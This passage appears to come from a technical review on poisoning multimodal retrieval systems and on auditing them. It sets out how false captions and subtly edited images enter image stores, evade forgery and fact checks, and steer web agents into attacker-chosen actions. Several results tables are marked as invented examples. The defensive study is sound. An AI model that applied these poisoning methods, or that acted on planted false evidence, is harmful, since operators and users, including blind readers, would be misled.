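| WebQA, FLAVA | 68.4% | 54.1% | 89.1% | 36.8%, 6.1% | 63.9% |
| WebQA, OpenCLIP | 78.5% | 64.8% | 94.1% | 34.5%, 4.5% | 66.7% |
| WebQA, SigLIP | 15.7% | 14.3% | 11.4% | 32.4%, 28.1% | 25.4% |

The paper's summary gives an attack success rate of up to 91%. That figure comes from tests on MultimodalQA with SigLIP, a retriever that found the right evidence for only 15.2% of questions before the attack. Few operators would use a search system that failed so often. For the other three retrievers on the same questions, the success rate was 48% to 53% with BLIP-2 and 37% to 40% with LLaVA. A weak retriever doesn't always favour the attacker, since SigLIP found few true entries and few false ones on WebQA.

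The scoring rule also inflates some of the rates. Edemacu and Shokri counted an attack as successful whenever the model's answer appeared in the false caption. By this rule, half of the attacks with CLIP on MultimodalQA succeeded, but the search returned the false caption for only 40.4% of questions. Some answers must therefore have matched a caption that the model never received, which can easily happen by chance with a short answer such as "blue". Scoring the system's answers from before the attack by the same rule would have shown how common such matches are.

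The fall in correct answers is better evidence that the attack works. With OpenCLIP on WebQA, the two retrieved entries included the right evidence for 64.8% of questions and the false caption for 94.1%, so they included both for at least 58.9%. Only 4.5% of all answers were correct, so when the model had both entries, it answered correctly at most about 8% of the time. These rates may not apply to current models, because BLIP-2 and LLaVA date from 2023 and gave the exact expected answer less than 60% of the time even without an attack.

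Rewording the question barely reduced the attack's success rate. With CLIP and BLIP-2, it fell from 50.0% to 48.5% on MultimodalQA and from 64.5% to 60.3% on WebQA. False captions aimed at one wording evidently also match other wordings with the same meaning.

Comparing captions with images did no better, because the similarity scores of true and false captions overlapped so much for all four retrievers that no threshold could separate them. This agrees with the earlier finding that CLIP-type scores often miss errors of detail. A caption that describes the right singer with the wrong earrings still fits the photograph well. Edemacu and Shokri suggest comparing individual regions of the image with the text, or checking whether several retrievers disagree, but they tested neither.

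### Edited images with harmless captions

Vis-Poison, the attack that Liang and colleagues published in August 2026, edits a detail of the image that a general caption is likely to omit, and leaves the text unchanged. In one case, the question is about the colour of the downspouts on a pub in Chester, which the edit changes from red to black. The caption stays true and still helps the search find the image.

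The researchers tested 1,260 edited images, each made for one question. They added these images to sets of up to 30,000 ordinary photographs from COCO or Flickr30k, two public collections, and had the search return one image. The caption search used captions written by nine models, and the image search used three encoders. Six models answered the questions. With both types of search, the answering model received only the image.

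In stores of 30,000 images, caption search returned the edited image for 57.2% to 88.0% of questions, and image search for 66.8% to 87.7%. The rate fell as the store grew. With GPT-5.4 captions of COCO photographs, it was 89.1% in a store of 1,000 images, 77.9% at 10,000 and 72.0% at 30,000.

When the answering model received the edited image, it gave the attacker's answer in 69.8% of cases on average. The attack's end-to-end success rate, which counts only cases where both steps failed, ranged from 40.16% to 65.40% in the largest stores. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did about as badly as the open models.

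Results differed considerably by type of edit:

| What the edit changed | Attacker's answer given |
|---|---|
| Colour | 86.9% |
| One object or part for another | 83.0% |
| Signs, labels and numbers | 78.6% |
| Surface or material | 76.3% |
| A person's pose or appearance | 74.0% |
| Shape | 59.2% |
| Scene or background | 58.7% |
| Number of objects | 58.0% |
| Position | 53.9% |

Signs and labels are the closest match to the date on the extinguisher's tag. Ordinary photo editing changed such a detail in almost four-fifths of the cases where the search returned the image. The perturbation tests didn't measure how often an attacker could change one.

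These rates include only the edits that another model approved, about 73% of the total. When Liang and colleagues counted every edit in a sample of 180, GPT-5.4 gave the attacker's answer in 60.0% of cases, compared with 73.9% for approved edits. An attacker can filter edits the same way before uploading them, so the higher figure is more useful for estimating the risk from a careful attacker.

Being able to answer a question correctly without an image gave the models limited protection. Liang and colleagues first asked each question without an image. They defined the override rate as the share of correctly answered questions for which the model switched to the attacker's answer after receiving the edited image. This rate averaged 62.4% and ranged from 59.6% to 65.1% across models. However, the models' instruction was to answer based on the retrieved image, so a model that reported black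 downspouts was following it. An auditor should measure the override rate with the instruction that the audited system uses.

The checks caught few of the edits. TruFor, a program that looks for traces of image forgery, flagged 7 of 180 edited images, or 3.89%. Its average score for them was 0.11, below its default threshold of 0.5. A second check examined the captions of the edited images for malicious instructions and compared their statements with information on the web. It blocked 22.78% of them. The researchers report no blocking rate for captions of the original images, so some of the blocking may have been unrelated to the edits.

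Retrieving three images instead of one reduced the rate at which models gave the attacker's answer from 70.6% to 63.1%. The reduction ranged from 3.3 to 11.1 percentage points across models.

### Whether the store held other images of the same subject

An edited photograph of the Chester pub is easy to find if no other photograph in the collection shows that pub. Liang and colleagues describe adding the edited images to COCO and Flickr30k, which contain everyday scenes such as kitchens, streets and dogs, but don't report adding the originals or other true images of the same subjects. Their search results therefore show how often an edited image ranks above mostly unrelated photographs, which is probably easier than ranking above a true photograph of the same thing.

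The same gap affects the test with three images. The two other photographs probably showed something else, so they could distract the model from the false evidence but seldom contradict it. Three photographs of the same pub, two of them showing red downspouts, might have helped much more.

The results suggest that if the original image were also in the store, it and the edited version would receive similar scores for most questions. In a sample of 180 pairs, the edited image's embedding was within a cosine distance of 0.2 of the original's in 98.9% of cases, and the embeddings of their captions were that close in 88.3%. A search that returned one image might pick either, and a search that returned several would often include both. An operator could use this to detect edits by looking for almost identical photographs that lead to different answers to the same question, although these may also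 be unedited pictures taken before and after a repaint.

An auditor should therefore test an image store that contains the true image, other views of the same subject and images of similar subjects, in roughly the proportions found in the real system. For example, a property company may have twenty photographs of each building but only one of each fire extinguisher.

### Other attacks on image stores

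Several earlier attacks changed both the image and its text. According to Edemacu and Shokri, MM-PoisonRAG heavily alters image-text pairs, either to produce a chosen false answer or to spoil answers in general. *PoisonedEye* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used one false entry to control the answer to a chosen query, and a variant covered a whole class of queries. Both attacks put false or malicious text in the store, which makes them easier to catch. In tests by Liang and colleagues, the caption check blocked every PoisonedEye entry and many from MM-PoisonRAG, compared with 22.78% of Vis-Poison's images.

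*Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) presents attacks that work without knowledge of the users' questions and use false entries that look clinically plausible. Medical data stores hold many images taken in a standard way that show nearly the same anatomy, so image scores probably differ little between these entries. In a mixed search, the caption may therefore determine which one comes first.

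Some systems store a picture of every document page and search these pictures directly, so a false page needs no separate caption. Shereen, Ristea and colleagues (2025), in *One Pic is All it Takes*, added a single page with an adversarial perturbation to stores of 1,000 and 1,538 pages. When the attacker knew both the retriever and the answering model, the page could control the answer to a chosen question. The attack seldom worked on models the attacker did not know.

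Pages generated by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which carried the false answer as visible text, did somewhat better on unknown models. In tests with a single target question, Gemini's pages ranked first in the search 60% to 100% of the time, compared with 20% to 40% for GPT-5's, but GPT-5's pages were better at producing the false answer.

Getting one page to appear for every question is harder. A page aimed at all questions came first for at least 90% of them when CLIP was the retriever, but with two retrievers designed for documents it never came first and reached the top five for at most 19%. Zhuang, Khramtsova and colleagues (2025) had more success with a similar attack. Their page reached the top ten for 41.9% of questions on a retriever called DSE and 26.4% on ColPali. An auditor can look for such a page by counting how often each entry appears in search results and inspecting any that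 come up for unrelated questions.

That count won't reveal a targeted attack. In Shereen and colleagues' tests with chosen questions, the search never returned the false page for an unrelated question. Random spot checks are likely to miss such pages, so auditors need to ask the specific questions for which a false answer would do harm.

### Scoring the search and the answer separately

Shereen and colleagues measured the search and the answer separately. They counted how often the search ranked the false page first. To test the answer, they gave the model the false page whether or not the search would have found it, and measured how similar its answer was to the attacker's, with 1 meaning identical.

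| Models the attacker knew | False page came first | Similarity to the attacker's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Retriever only | 76% | 0.45 |
| Answering model only | 0% | 0.85 |
| Neither | 0% | 0.46 |

The similarity of 0.46 in the last row is roughly what an ineffective attack produces, probably because true and false answers to the same question share many words. In the first row, only the search failed. In the second, the answering model failed, but in normal use it never received the page. A single end-to-end score would have been low in both cases, even though one of the steps had a serious weakness. If the operator later changed the retriever, the weakness in the answering model could start to matter.

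For an audit, three rates are enough:

search rate = questions for which the search returns the false entry / all questions

answer rate = questions that get the false answer when the tester inserts the false entry / all questions

end-to-end rate = questions for which both happen in normal use / all questions

If the two steps fail independently, the end-to-end rate is about the search rate multiplied by the answer rate. In the Vis-Poison tests on COCO, the highest search rate with captions was 79.8%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an answer rate of 69.5%. Their product is 55.5%, close to the highest end-to-end rate measured for that model, 55.9%. A large gap between the product and the measured rate would mean that the entries the search finds most easily are also unusually good or bad at misleading the model.

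The auditor starts with a copy of the store and a list of questions with known answers. Users' real questions are best, along with any that concern safety or money. For each question, the auditor writes one plausible false answer and makes two false entries for it, one with a false caption on an unedited photograph and one with an edited photograph that the system's own captioner describes. The auditor then tests the two kinds separately, adding one false entry per question and leaving the true entries in place.

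Each question goes through the system four times:

1. On the clean store, to measure how often the search finds the true entry and how often the answer matches the false one by chance.
2. With the false entry in the store, to record what the search returns and what the model answers.
3. With the false entry inserted by hand, to measure the answer rate. If the system normally uses five entries, the other four should be those that the search would have returned.
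4. With the true entry inserted by hand, to check that the model can answer correctly when it has the right evidence.

The tester should repeat the second run with several wordings of each question. People who don't know which run an answer came from should judge a sample of the answers, because word matching can count an answer as a success when it contains the expected words only by chance.

The table shows invented results for 200 questions. The false entries are photographs of similar objects with false captions, and the search returns one entry.

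| Search method | True entry found, clean store | False entry found | False answer, end to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions only | 180 (90%) | 150 (75%) | 105 (52.5%) |
| Equal mix | 186 (93%) | 110 (55%) | 77 (38.5%) |
| Mix with 90% image weight | 164 (82%) | 40 (20%) | 28 (14%) |

Suppose also that the model gives the false answer to 140 of the 200 questions (70%) when the tester inserts the false entry by hand, and to 4 when the store is clean. Raising the image weight from 50% to 90% cuts the end-to-end rate by nearly two-thirds, but the search then misses the true entry for 22 more questions. The change also does nothing to strengthen the answering step, so an attacker who found another way to the top of the results would still succeed 70% of the time.

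A high search rate is a reason to change the weights, rescale the scores or restrict who can write captions. Changing the answering model's input or checking its evidence before it answers makes sense when the answer rate is high.

Returning more entries can help, but the auditor has to test this with an attack adapted to it. When Shereen and colleagues returned five pages instead of one, a targeted attack with CLIP as the retriever stopped working, and the similarity to the attacker's answer fell from 1.00 to about zero. An adaptive attack brought the similarity back to 0.57 with CLIP, but it stayed near zero with the two document retrievers. Shereen and colleagues also had vision-language models judge whether the answers were relevant and supported by the pages. Two of the three models gave almost every attacked answer a very low score, but adaptive attacks raised those scores to between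 0.79 and 1.00. An attack adapted to one judge didn't fool the others, so using a judge that the attacker can't identify gives some protection.

### Asking the image the user's question

A general caption leaves out most of what an image shows, so the auditor can give the image and the user's question to a vision-language model, without the stored caption, and compare its reply with the caption and the system's answer. This model should be different from the captioner, since models are poor at finding errors in their own captions.

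An auditor can test directly for a false caption on a true photograph by comparing the caption with what the model reads from the image. If the caption gives the inspection date as November 2026 and the model reads "March 2026" from the inspection tag in the photograph, the two conflict. The test works only if the image shows the answer. If the tag is too small to read, the model should be able to reply that it can't tell, and the auditor should record the caption as unconfirmed.

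An edited photograph is harder to catch this way, because a model will correctly read a false date on an edited tag. But the model's answer does state the false detail, so someone can check it. In the Vis-Poison tests, the fact-checker received a general caption that often left out the edited detail. If it had received the statement that the pub's downspouts were black, it could have searched for that claim. The researchers didn't test this, and it would help only with public facts, since the web has no record of, for example, when somebody inspected a particular extinguisher.

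The check also raises false alarms. When the six answering models received the original, unedited images, they answered 83.6% of the questions correctly on average, so about one reply in six could conflict with the truth even when the captions are honest. The models were right 93.4% of the time on the easier half of the questions and 73.7% on the harder half. An auditor should measure the error rate on trusted images from the system and set aside types of question that the model can't answer reliably.

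Asking every possible question about every image in advance would be impractical, since ten questions for each of a million images would take ten million model calls. A system can instead ask only about the images that the search returns, which adds one call per image to each answer. For a few critical facts, such as inspection dates or dosage labels, asking once when the image enters the store may be worth the extra calls.

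### Comparing independent sources

When a photograph and its caption are false in the same way, only another source can reveal the error. *DenialRAG* (2026) lists five defences for text-based systems, all of which work after a false document has entered the store. One of them, RobustRAG, divides the retrieved texts into groups, gets an answer from each group and takes a vote. The same method can work with images, with the model answering the question from each photograph alone so one false entry can't influence how it reads the others.

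If a search returns five photographs of the same pub and one has edited downspouts, the vote on their color is four to one for red. If the other four photographs show different pubs, the model should abstain on them, and the edited image wins one vote to none. The system should therefore require at least two entries that show the answer. It also has to let the model abstain, because a model forced to answer from an irrelevant picture might guess.

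Voting protects the answer only if true entries outnumber false ones. *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (2026) points out that an attacker can break this condition by adding enough false entries. The vote depends on their share of the retrieved entries, which can be much larger than their share of the store. In *Spa-VLM*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reported attack success rates above 80% with five false entries in stores of 100,000 and two million. If a search returns five results, five well-chosen false entries could take every place.

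The sources also have to be independent. If each of three sources has a 5% chance of being wrong and their errors are unrelated, at least two are wrong in only 0.7% of cases. But if all three photographs came from the same supplier, one dishonest person could falsify them all. Resized copies of one photograph, or several captions written from it, should count as a single source. The auditor needs source records to group entries by origin, and shouldn't count entries of unknown origin as independent.

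Two of the other defences that *DenialRAG* lists use the answering model's own knowledge as an additional source, but this would cause many false alarms for questions about particular images. The models in the Vis-Poison tests answered 49.3% of the questions correctly without an image and 83.6% with the original image, so a true image corrected a wrong answer for at least a third of the questions. A system that treated every conflict between the model's knowledge and a retrieved image as suspicious would flag the cases in which the search was most useful. Half of the test questions were deliberately hard, so the share may be lower elsewhere, but a model has no prior knowledge of a company's own extinguishers.

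To test how well comparing sources works, the auditor can add one false entry per question, then two, and so on until false entries fill the results, and record when the answers change. The auditor should test questions with many true images separately from those with only one. A vote can't settle a question with only one true image, so the system can show the photograph with its answer and say that the answer rests on a single source. If a wrong answer could cause harm, a person should check the fact outside the image store, for example by reading the tag on the extinguisher.

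## How a false description affects later reasoning and action

Once a search has returned a false caption, the damage depends on the model that uses it to answer or act. A model that receives only the caption can't check it against the image, and a model that also receives the image may follow the caption anyway. In tests on shopping, classified-ad and discussion websites, an attack on a separate captioner made a GPT-4o agent carry out the attacker's goal in 31% of cases. When the agent worked without captions, an attack that altered pixels succeeded in 10% of cases.

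### The limit on reasoning from captions alone

Suppose a captioner C turns an image x into a caption C(x), and a later model g answers a question q from that caption alone:

a = g(q, C(x))

If two images x₁ and x₂ have the same caption, g receives the same input for both, so

C(x₁) = C(x₂) implies g(q, C(x₁)) = g(q, C(x₂))

This is true of every g, so a more capable model doesn't help. If the two images have different correct answers, at least one of the system's answers is wrong. A model that chooses its answers partly at random gives each answer with the same probability for both images, so its expected accuracy on the pair can't exceed 50%.

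For example, two photographs each show an extinguisher beside a grey door. The tag on one reads "Inspected March 2026" and the tag on the other reads "Inspected March 2021", but the captioner describes both as "red fire extinguisher beside grey door, with paper tag". When a user asks whether the inspection is overdue, the best the later model can do is give the more common answer:

best accuracy for caption c = the largest P(y | c) over all answers y

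If 70 of 100 photographs with this caption show a recent inspection, no model can answer correctly for more than 70 of them. A model can decline to answer, which avoids a false answer but doesn't give the user the true one.

An attacker can exploit this limit by giving an image a caption that fits a different kind of image. If a perturbation makes the captioner describe the extinguisher as "a bicycle leaning on a fence", the later model receives the same input as it would for a real bicycle. Nearly all images with that caption probably do show bicycles, so even a perfect reasoner would conclude that this one does too. It would need further information to distinguish the two cases, such as the supplier's records, a second caption or the image itself.

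How much information an unmanipulated caption leaves out depends on the question. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), a judge model assessed 12,000 answers to questions that came with an unsuitable or blank image, once from captions and once from the images. Its two verdicts agreed for 97.9% of the answers. Agreement fell to 95.5% when the unsuitable image came from the same domain as the right one, because captions distinguish similar images less well.

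The effect of an attack therefore depends on what the later model receives.

| Later model receives | If someone edits the stored caption | If someone perturbs the image before captioning |
|---|---|---|
| Caption only | The model can't correct the error | The model can't correct the error |
| Image only | The answer is safe, though the search may return the wrong image | The perturbation has to mislead the later model directly |
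| Both | The result depends on which source the model follows | The later model may see the true scene, or the image may seem to confirm the false caption |

### Web agents with and without a captioner

Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, tested web agents, programs in which a model reads pages and then clicks, types or answers. In their 200 tasks, the attacker was an ordinary user of the site, such as a seller, who could alter only their own listing. Some attacks aimed to make the agent report a false colour or price, and others to make it add an item to the cart or post a comment. In the image attacks, the attacker altered one picture that filled less than 5% of the page, with a perturbation limit of 16.

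Every agent received a screenshot of the page, and two of the three designs added captions of the images on it. The table shows the results for agents running on GPT-4o.

| Source of the captions | Captions that served the attacker's goal | Attacker's goal achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Separate public captioner | 92% | 31% |
| GPT-4o itself | 38% | 19% |
| No captions | Not applicable | 10% |

The captioner accounts for only part of the difference, because the attacker could compute perturbations directly on the public captioner. For the other two designs, the attacker had to compute them on CLIP models and rely on them transferring. Transfer attacks have become much stronger since 2024, so the 19% and 10% may understate the current risk to agents without a public captioner.

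The first row also shows that a false caption often misled the model even when it also had an accurate screenshot. About a third of the public captioner's false captions led to the attacker's goal, compared with half of GPT-4o's own, possibly because the same perturbation also affected how GPT-4o read the screenshot. An older model, GPT-4V, carried out the attacker's goal in 67% of cases when the attack targeted the public captioner.

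Adding a second model to review the agent's work helped only if that model received a true caption. Wu, Shah and colleagues tested an evaluator, which can reject a result and make the agent try again, and a value function, which scores possible actions so the agent can choose the best.

| Added component | Attacker's goal achieved, component given true captions | Attacker's goal achieved, component given false captions |
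|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | 25% | 36% |
| Value function | 26% | 38% |

Without an evaluator or a value function, the rate was 31%. An evaluator that read the false caption accepted more harmful actions. It also sometimes rejected correct actions and gave advice that steered the second attempt towards the attacker's goal. When the agent's main model received true captions and only the evaluator or the value function received a false one, the agent still carried out the attacker's goal in 8% of cases.

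Neither telling the agent to trust the images over their descriptions nor telling it to stop if it noticed a conflict lowered the attack's success rate. Paraphrasing the captions lowered it from 31% to 27.5%. The rate fell almost to zero when GPT-4o wrote a new caption for each image separately and replaced any stored caption that conflicted with the new one. That check needs many extra model calls, since 70% of the pages had more than ten images. An attacker could also target the check itself, because the transfer attack had already corrupted 38% of GPT-4o's captions.

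Accurate text can also reduce the effect of an altered image. In a simulation with four pictures on a blank page, the transfer attack misled the model in 29% of cases when the altered picture was small and had no text beside it, and in 13% when text described the original pictures. For a large picture on a small page, the rate was 55% without text and 38% with it. Removing all captions would therefore stop false captions from misleading the model, but it may make the model more vulnerable to altered images.

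### Which source models follow when text and image disagree

Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Words or Vision*, gave ten models 5,500 questions about images, each with a true text, a false text or an unrelated one. They first recorded each model's answer from the image alone and from the text alone. For questions where those two answers differed, they measured how often the answer from both sources together matched each one:

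text preference ratio = answers matching the text / (answers matching the text + answers matching the image)

If 30 of 100 answers match the text, 50 match the image and 20 match neither, the ratio is 30/80, or 37.5%.

With false text about everyday photographs, the ratio was 10% for Claude Sonnet, 27% for GPT-4o, 83% for Claude Haiku and 86% for the open model LLaVA-NeXT-7B. LLaVA's accuracy fell from 79% to 29%. Every model's prompt included a warning that the text might contain errors. The ratio can understate the damage because it leaves out answers that match neither source. Qwen2-VL-7B's ratio was only 29%, but its accuracy fell from 86% to 51%.

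Models were more likely to follow the text when it was relevant to the question, and one model did so more often when the text came before the image. Asking Qwen2-VL-7B to focus on the image instead of the text lowered its average ratio only from 16.8% to 14.2%. Extra training worked much better. After training on 1,000 examples that mixed true, false and unrelated text, LLaVA's accuracy with false text rose from 29% to 71%, but its accuracy with true text fell from 92% to 88%.

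More recent models still vary widely. Oamen, Osei and colleagues (2026), in *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?*, put two or three false claims into the captions of 100 scientific charts and asked eight models to describe the charts. They counted how often each description followed the chart rather than the caption on the disputed points, and scored its overall quality out of 100.

| Model | Quality, no caption | Quality, false caption | False claims on which the description followed the chart |
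|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.3 | 91.3 | 89% |
| GPT-5.2 | 89.6 | 91.3 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 82.0 | 84.8 | 74% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 82.6 | 83.4 | 54% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 78.5 | 83.0 | 43% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 60.9 | 70.9 | 38% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 77.3 | 78.3 | 30% |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 59.5 | 61.7 | 5% |

All eight models wrote better descriptions with a partly false caption than with none, because the true parts helped them cover more of the chart. An operator who monitored only average quality would see an improvement while false claims entered the output.

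A model can follow text often without having a general bias towards it. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, found that a simple sum predicted the choices of four small open models fairly well:

s = βₜeₜ + βᵥeᵥ + π

Here eₜ is the strength of the evidence from the text and eᵥ that from the image, each measured by giving the model only that source. The weights βₜ and βᵥ are fixed for a given model and type of image, and π is the model's preference before it receives either source. The model gives the text's answer with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), so a positive s favours the text.

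Suppose a caption gives a false inspection date with strength 4, the photograph supports the true date with strength −3, and π is zero. With equal weights of 1, s is 1 and the model has a 73% probability of giving the false date. Lowering the text's weight to 0.6 makes s −0.6 and reduces the probability to 35%. If the pipeline then shrinks the photograph until the tag is hard to read, and the image's strength weakens from −3 to −1, the probability rises to 80%.

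In the experiments, unaltered text supplied 1.4 to 3.8 times as much evidence as the image, probably because the text stated the answer outright while the model had to work it out from the image. Because of this difference in evidence, Qwen3.5-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash could still follow the text even though they gave images more weight. On scanned documents, a slight blur was enough to switch Qwen3.5-4B from the image's answer to the text's. A date on a small tag is the same kind of fine detail. Counting many objects from an image is also hard, and *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that models stopped correcting a false count in the prompt as the true number of objects rose.

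Results from one kind of image may not apply to another. In *Which Source Wins?*, Ghosh, Gupta and Wang (2026) made either the image or the text harder to read and measured how far models shifted towards the other source. When the sources were two arithmetic problems, one of them shown as an image, five of six open models shifted more when the text was damaged. When the sources were a chart and a written report, all six shifted more when the chart was damaged. GPT-5.6 Luna showed the same pattern in both tests, and Gemini 3.5 Flash showed it with the charts.

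Models seldom report conflicting evidence unless asked to, and instead choose a side. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste, 2026) altered images and questions so that no reliable answer was possible, in some cases by adding a contradiction. Under ordinary prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to answer 1.2% of the altered science and engineering questions and GPT-5 declined 4.9%. The models tended to decline when evidence was missing, but they tended to reconcile evidence that conflicted.

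A prompt that stressed the consequences of wrong answers raised these rates to 41.7% and 37.2%. It also lowered accuracy on answerable questions by one percentage point for Claude and 6.5 points for GPT-5. With a second model verifying the answers, Claude declined 82.9% of the unanswerable questions, but its accuracy on the answerable ones fell from 60.7% to 38.2%.

### When the reader cannot see the picture

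Blind and low-vision people use AI descriptions to read labels, identify objects and follow what is on a screen. Much like a caption-only model, someone who can't see the picture can't check the description against it, but they can use touch, background knowledge and help from other people.

*Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (2025) reports that people check descriptions by feeling the object, photographing it again from another angle, or running the same picture through several apps and comparing the results. Participants in *Say It My Way* (2026) also compared descriptions across AI tools, but they checked less often when a tool was reading text aloud. This is worrying because a wrong date or dosage can sound as plausible as the right one.

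These checks don't catch every error. *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026) cites earlier research in which blind users had developed many ways to verify AI output but still found errors hard to detect. One participant in *More Than Just Access* (2026) noticed a wrong measurement only because they already knew the subject. In *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026), one participant would double-check anything about medicine, but participants often blamed less serious errors on their own camera angle or lighting. A user who blames the photo has little reason to suspect that the description was manipulated.

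All five studies concern ordinary errors, not deliberate attacks on descriptions for blind or low-vision people, so the risk of such attacks is inferred from attacks on the same kinds of captioner. The risk also depends on where the picture comes from. If a user photographs a real object, an attacker can't easily perturb the file but can put a false label on the object. Taking another photograph wouldn't remove the label, though touch might reveal that the object is something else.

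An attacker may control both the pixels and the alt text of a picture on a web page, and the user has no object to touch or photograph again. If the alt text is false, a screen reader reads it aloud without a model checking it against the picture. Describing a perturbed picture with several apps gives limited protection, because the strongest transfer attack of 2026 misled each tested model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google more than half the time. Showing users several descriptions can expose an unstable one, but a successful attack may put the same false object in all of them.

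### Swapping captions while the image stays the same

An auditor can measure the effect of a false caption by giving the system the same photograph with a true caption and then with a false one. Any consistent difference in the answers or actions must come from the caption.

The two captions should have the same length and structure and differ in one fact. A useful rule from *MMPCBench* (2026) is that the disputed fact must be visible in the image and that changing it must affect the correct answer. For the extinguisher, the true caption could give the inspection date as March 2026 and the false one as March 2021. A person first confirms that the date is legible in the image at the size the model receives. The test then checks whether the model calls the inspection overdue and whether an agent books a new one.

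Public test sets such as MC² (2,000 examples) and CLASH, both described in *Beyond Modality Preference* (2026), can help an operator choose between models. They can't replace a test on the operator's own images, because preferences differ so much from one kind of image to another.

The auditor runs each item under five conditions:

1. The photograph with no caption.
2. The photograph with the true caption.
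3. The same again, to measure how often results change by chance.
4. The photograph with the false caption.
5. The false caption with no photograph, to confirm that the caption can produce the false answer and to show what a caption-only design would do.

The main test uses the system's real prompt and its usual order of text and image. A second version can label the inputs "Source A" and "Source B" and swap the labels between items, as Ghosh and colleagues did, so that neither source appears to be the main one. If the false caption has much less influence in that version, the wording of the real prompt accounts for some of the caption's influence.

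Auditors need to score an agent's actions separately from its answers, because an agent may state the right date and still book the wrong inspection. The auditor runs the agent in a copy of the environment and checks what the agent changed there rather than what it reports. Wu, Shah and colleagues wrote a separate check for each task, such as whether the target product was in the cart. They also started each run on the page with the altered listing, because otherwise a low success rate might only mean that the agent never reached that page.

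This table gives invented results for 200 items.

| Input | Correct answer | False caption's answer | Declined or reported a conflict | Other wrong answer | Harmful action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph only | 150 | 6 | 10 | 34 | 5 |
| Photograph, true caption | 184 | 2 | 2 | 12 | 2 |
| Same, second run | 182 | 2 | 3 | 13 | 2 |
| Photograph, false caption | 96 | 74 | 16 | 14 | 41 |
| False caption only | 6 | 180 | 8 | 6 | 101 |

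The false caption raised the share of false answers from 1% to 37% and the share of harmful actions from 1% to about 20%. With 200 items, the 37% is accurate to within about seven percentage points. Chance can't explain the increases, since the two runs with the true caption gave nearly the same results. Access to the photograph prevented more than half of the false answers that a caption-only system would give. Removing captions from the final step would protect the system from false captions, but it would lose 34 correct answers out of 200 when the captions are true.

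The totals don't show which items changed, so the auditor also compares the results item by item:

switch rate = items that change from the correct answer to the false caption's answer / items correct with the true caption

If 70 of the 184 correct answers switch, the rate is 38%. The same formula works for actions. *CARGO-VL* (2026), a training method for handling such conflicts, similarly scores matched versions of an item as a group. A good system keeps its answer when the change in the evidence doesn't matter, follows the reliable source when the change does matter, and declines to answer when neither source supports an answer.

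If a second model reviews the agent's work, the auditor repeats the test, giving the false caption to the agent only, to the reviewer only, and to both. A reviewer that catches errors only when it has a true caption gives little protection in a pipeline where both models read the same index. Such a reviewer should receive the image or a caption from another source.

For a service used by blind or low-vision people, the test should also include some of those users. With their consent, the auditor gives them true and false descriptions of harmless objects in random order and asks after each one how sure they are and what they would do next. Each participant should get either the true or the false description of each object, because hearing both would reveal the error. After the test, the auditor explains which descriptions were false and compares how often participants questioned the true and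 the false ones.

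## Sampling captions, tracing their sources and repairing the damage

If a test shows that false captions reach users, the operator has to find them, trace their sources and undo their effects. People can read only a small part of a large collection, so the choice of sample matters. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of 1,000 false image-caption pairs among 400 million, they would have to check about 1.2 million pairs at random. If all 1,000 were in a known group of 20,000, checking 59 random pairs from that group would be enough. Deleting the known false pairs may not repair a model trained on them. In one study, retraining failed to repair the model even when developers had found and removed 80% of the manipulated data.

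### How many captions to read

If an attacker has falsified a share p of the pairs in a collection, a random pair has a probability of 1 − p of not being one of them. The probability of missing them all in n draws is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of drawing at least one, this has to fall to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

For small values of p, n is about 3/p.

The 1,000 images that Carlini and colleagues replaced in LAION-400M make up 0.00025% of the dataset, so p is 0.0000025 and n is about 1.2 million pairs. At one minute per pair, the review would take 20,000 hours, or about ten years of full-time work for one person. In a group of 20,000 pairs that contains all 1,000, p is 5% and n is 2.996/0.0513, or 58.4. A reviewer could check the required 59 pairs in an hour.

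This saves work only if the auditor knows which group to check. A collection of 400 million image-caption pairs contains 20,000 groups of 20,000 pairs, so checking 59 pairs from every group would mean reading 1.18 million. Checking only the 50 subjects where a false caption would do the most harm reduces that to 2,950.

Reviewers also have to recognise a false pair when they see one. If they recognise a share r of them, the formula becomes

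n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − rp)

The auditor can measure r, the share of false pairs that reviewers catch, by mixing known false pairs into the sample. If reviewers catch 45 of 50, r is 0.9 and the required sample grows from 59 to 66. If they catch half, it grows to 119. For attacks such as Shadowcast, whose captions match what a person sees in the image, r is close to zero and no practical sample is large enough.

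If reviewers find no false pairs in a sample of 59, they can be 95% confident that recognisable false pairs make up less than about 5% of the group, but not that the group is clean. Lowering that limit to 1% takes 299 pairs. Reviewers will also find ordinary mistakes, about three in 59 if the captioner gets 5% of captions wrong, so they should record what each false caption claims and where it came from.

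### Sampling by subject, source and date

The auditor should group pairs by subject twice, once by the words in the caption and once by what the image shows. Suppose an attacker has captioned 1,000 photographs of fire extinguishers as bicycles. If the collection has 400,000 captions about bicycles, 0.25% of them are false, and the auditor needs a random sample of 1,197 pairs for a 95% chance of finding at least one. If it has 20,000 photographs of extinguishers, 5% of them have false captions, and a sample of 59 gives the same chance. Software can group the images by their embeddings, but a perturbation may put an image in the wrong group, so the auditor should use an encoder unrelated to the captioner's.

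Grouping by source works well when an attacker controls a whole account or website. If 30% of a supplier's pairs are false, checking nine of its pairs at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one false pair. Checking an archive with 200 suppliers this way would require 1,800 pairs.

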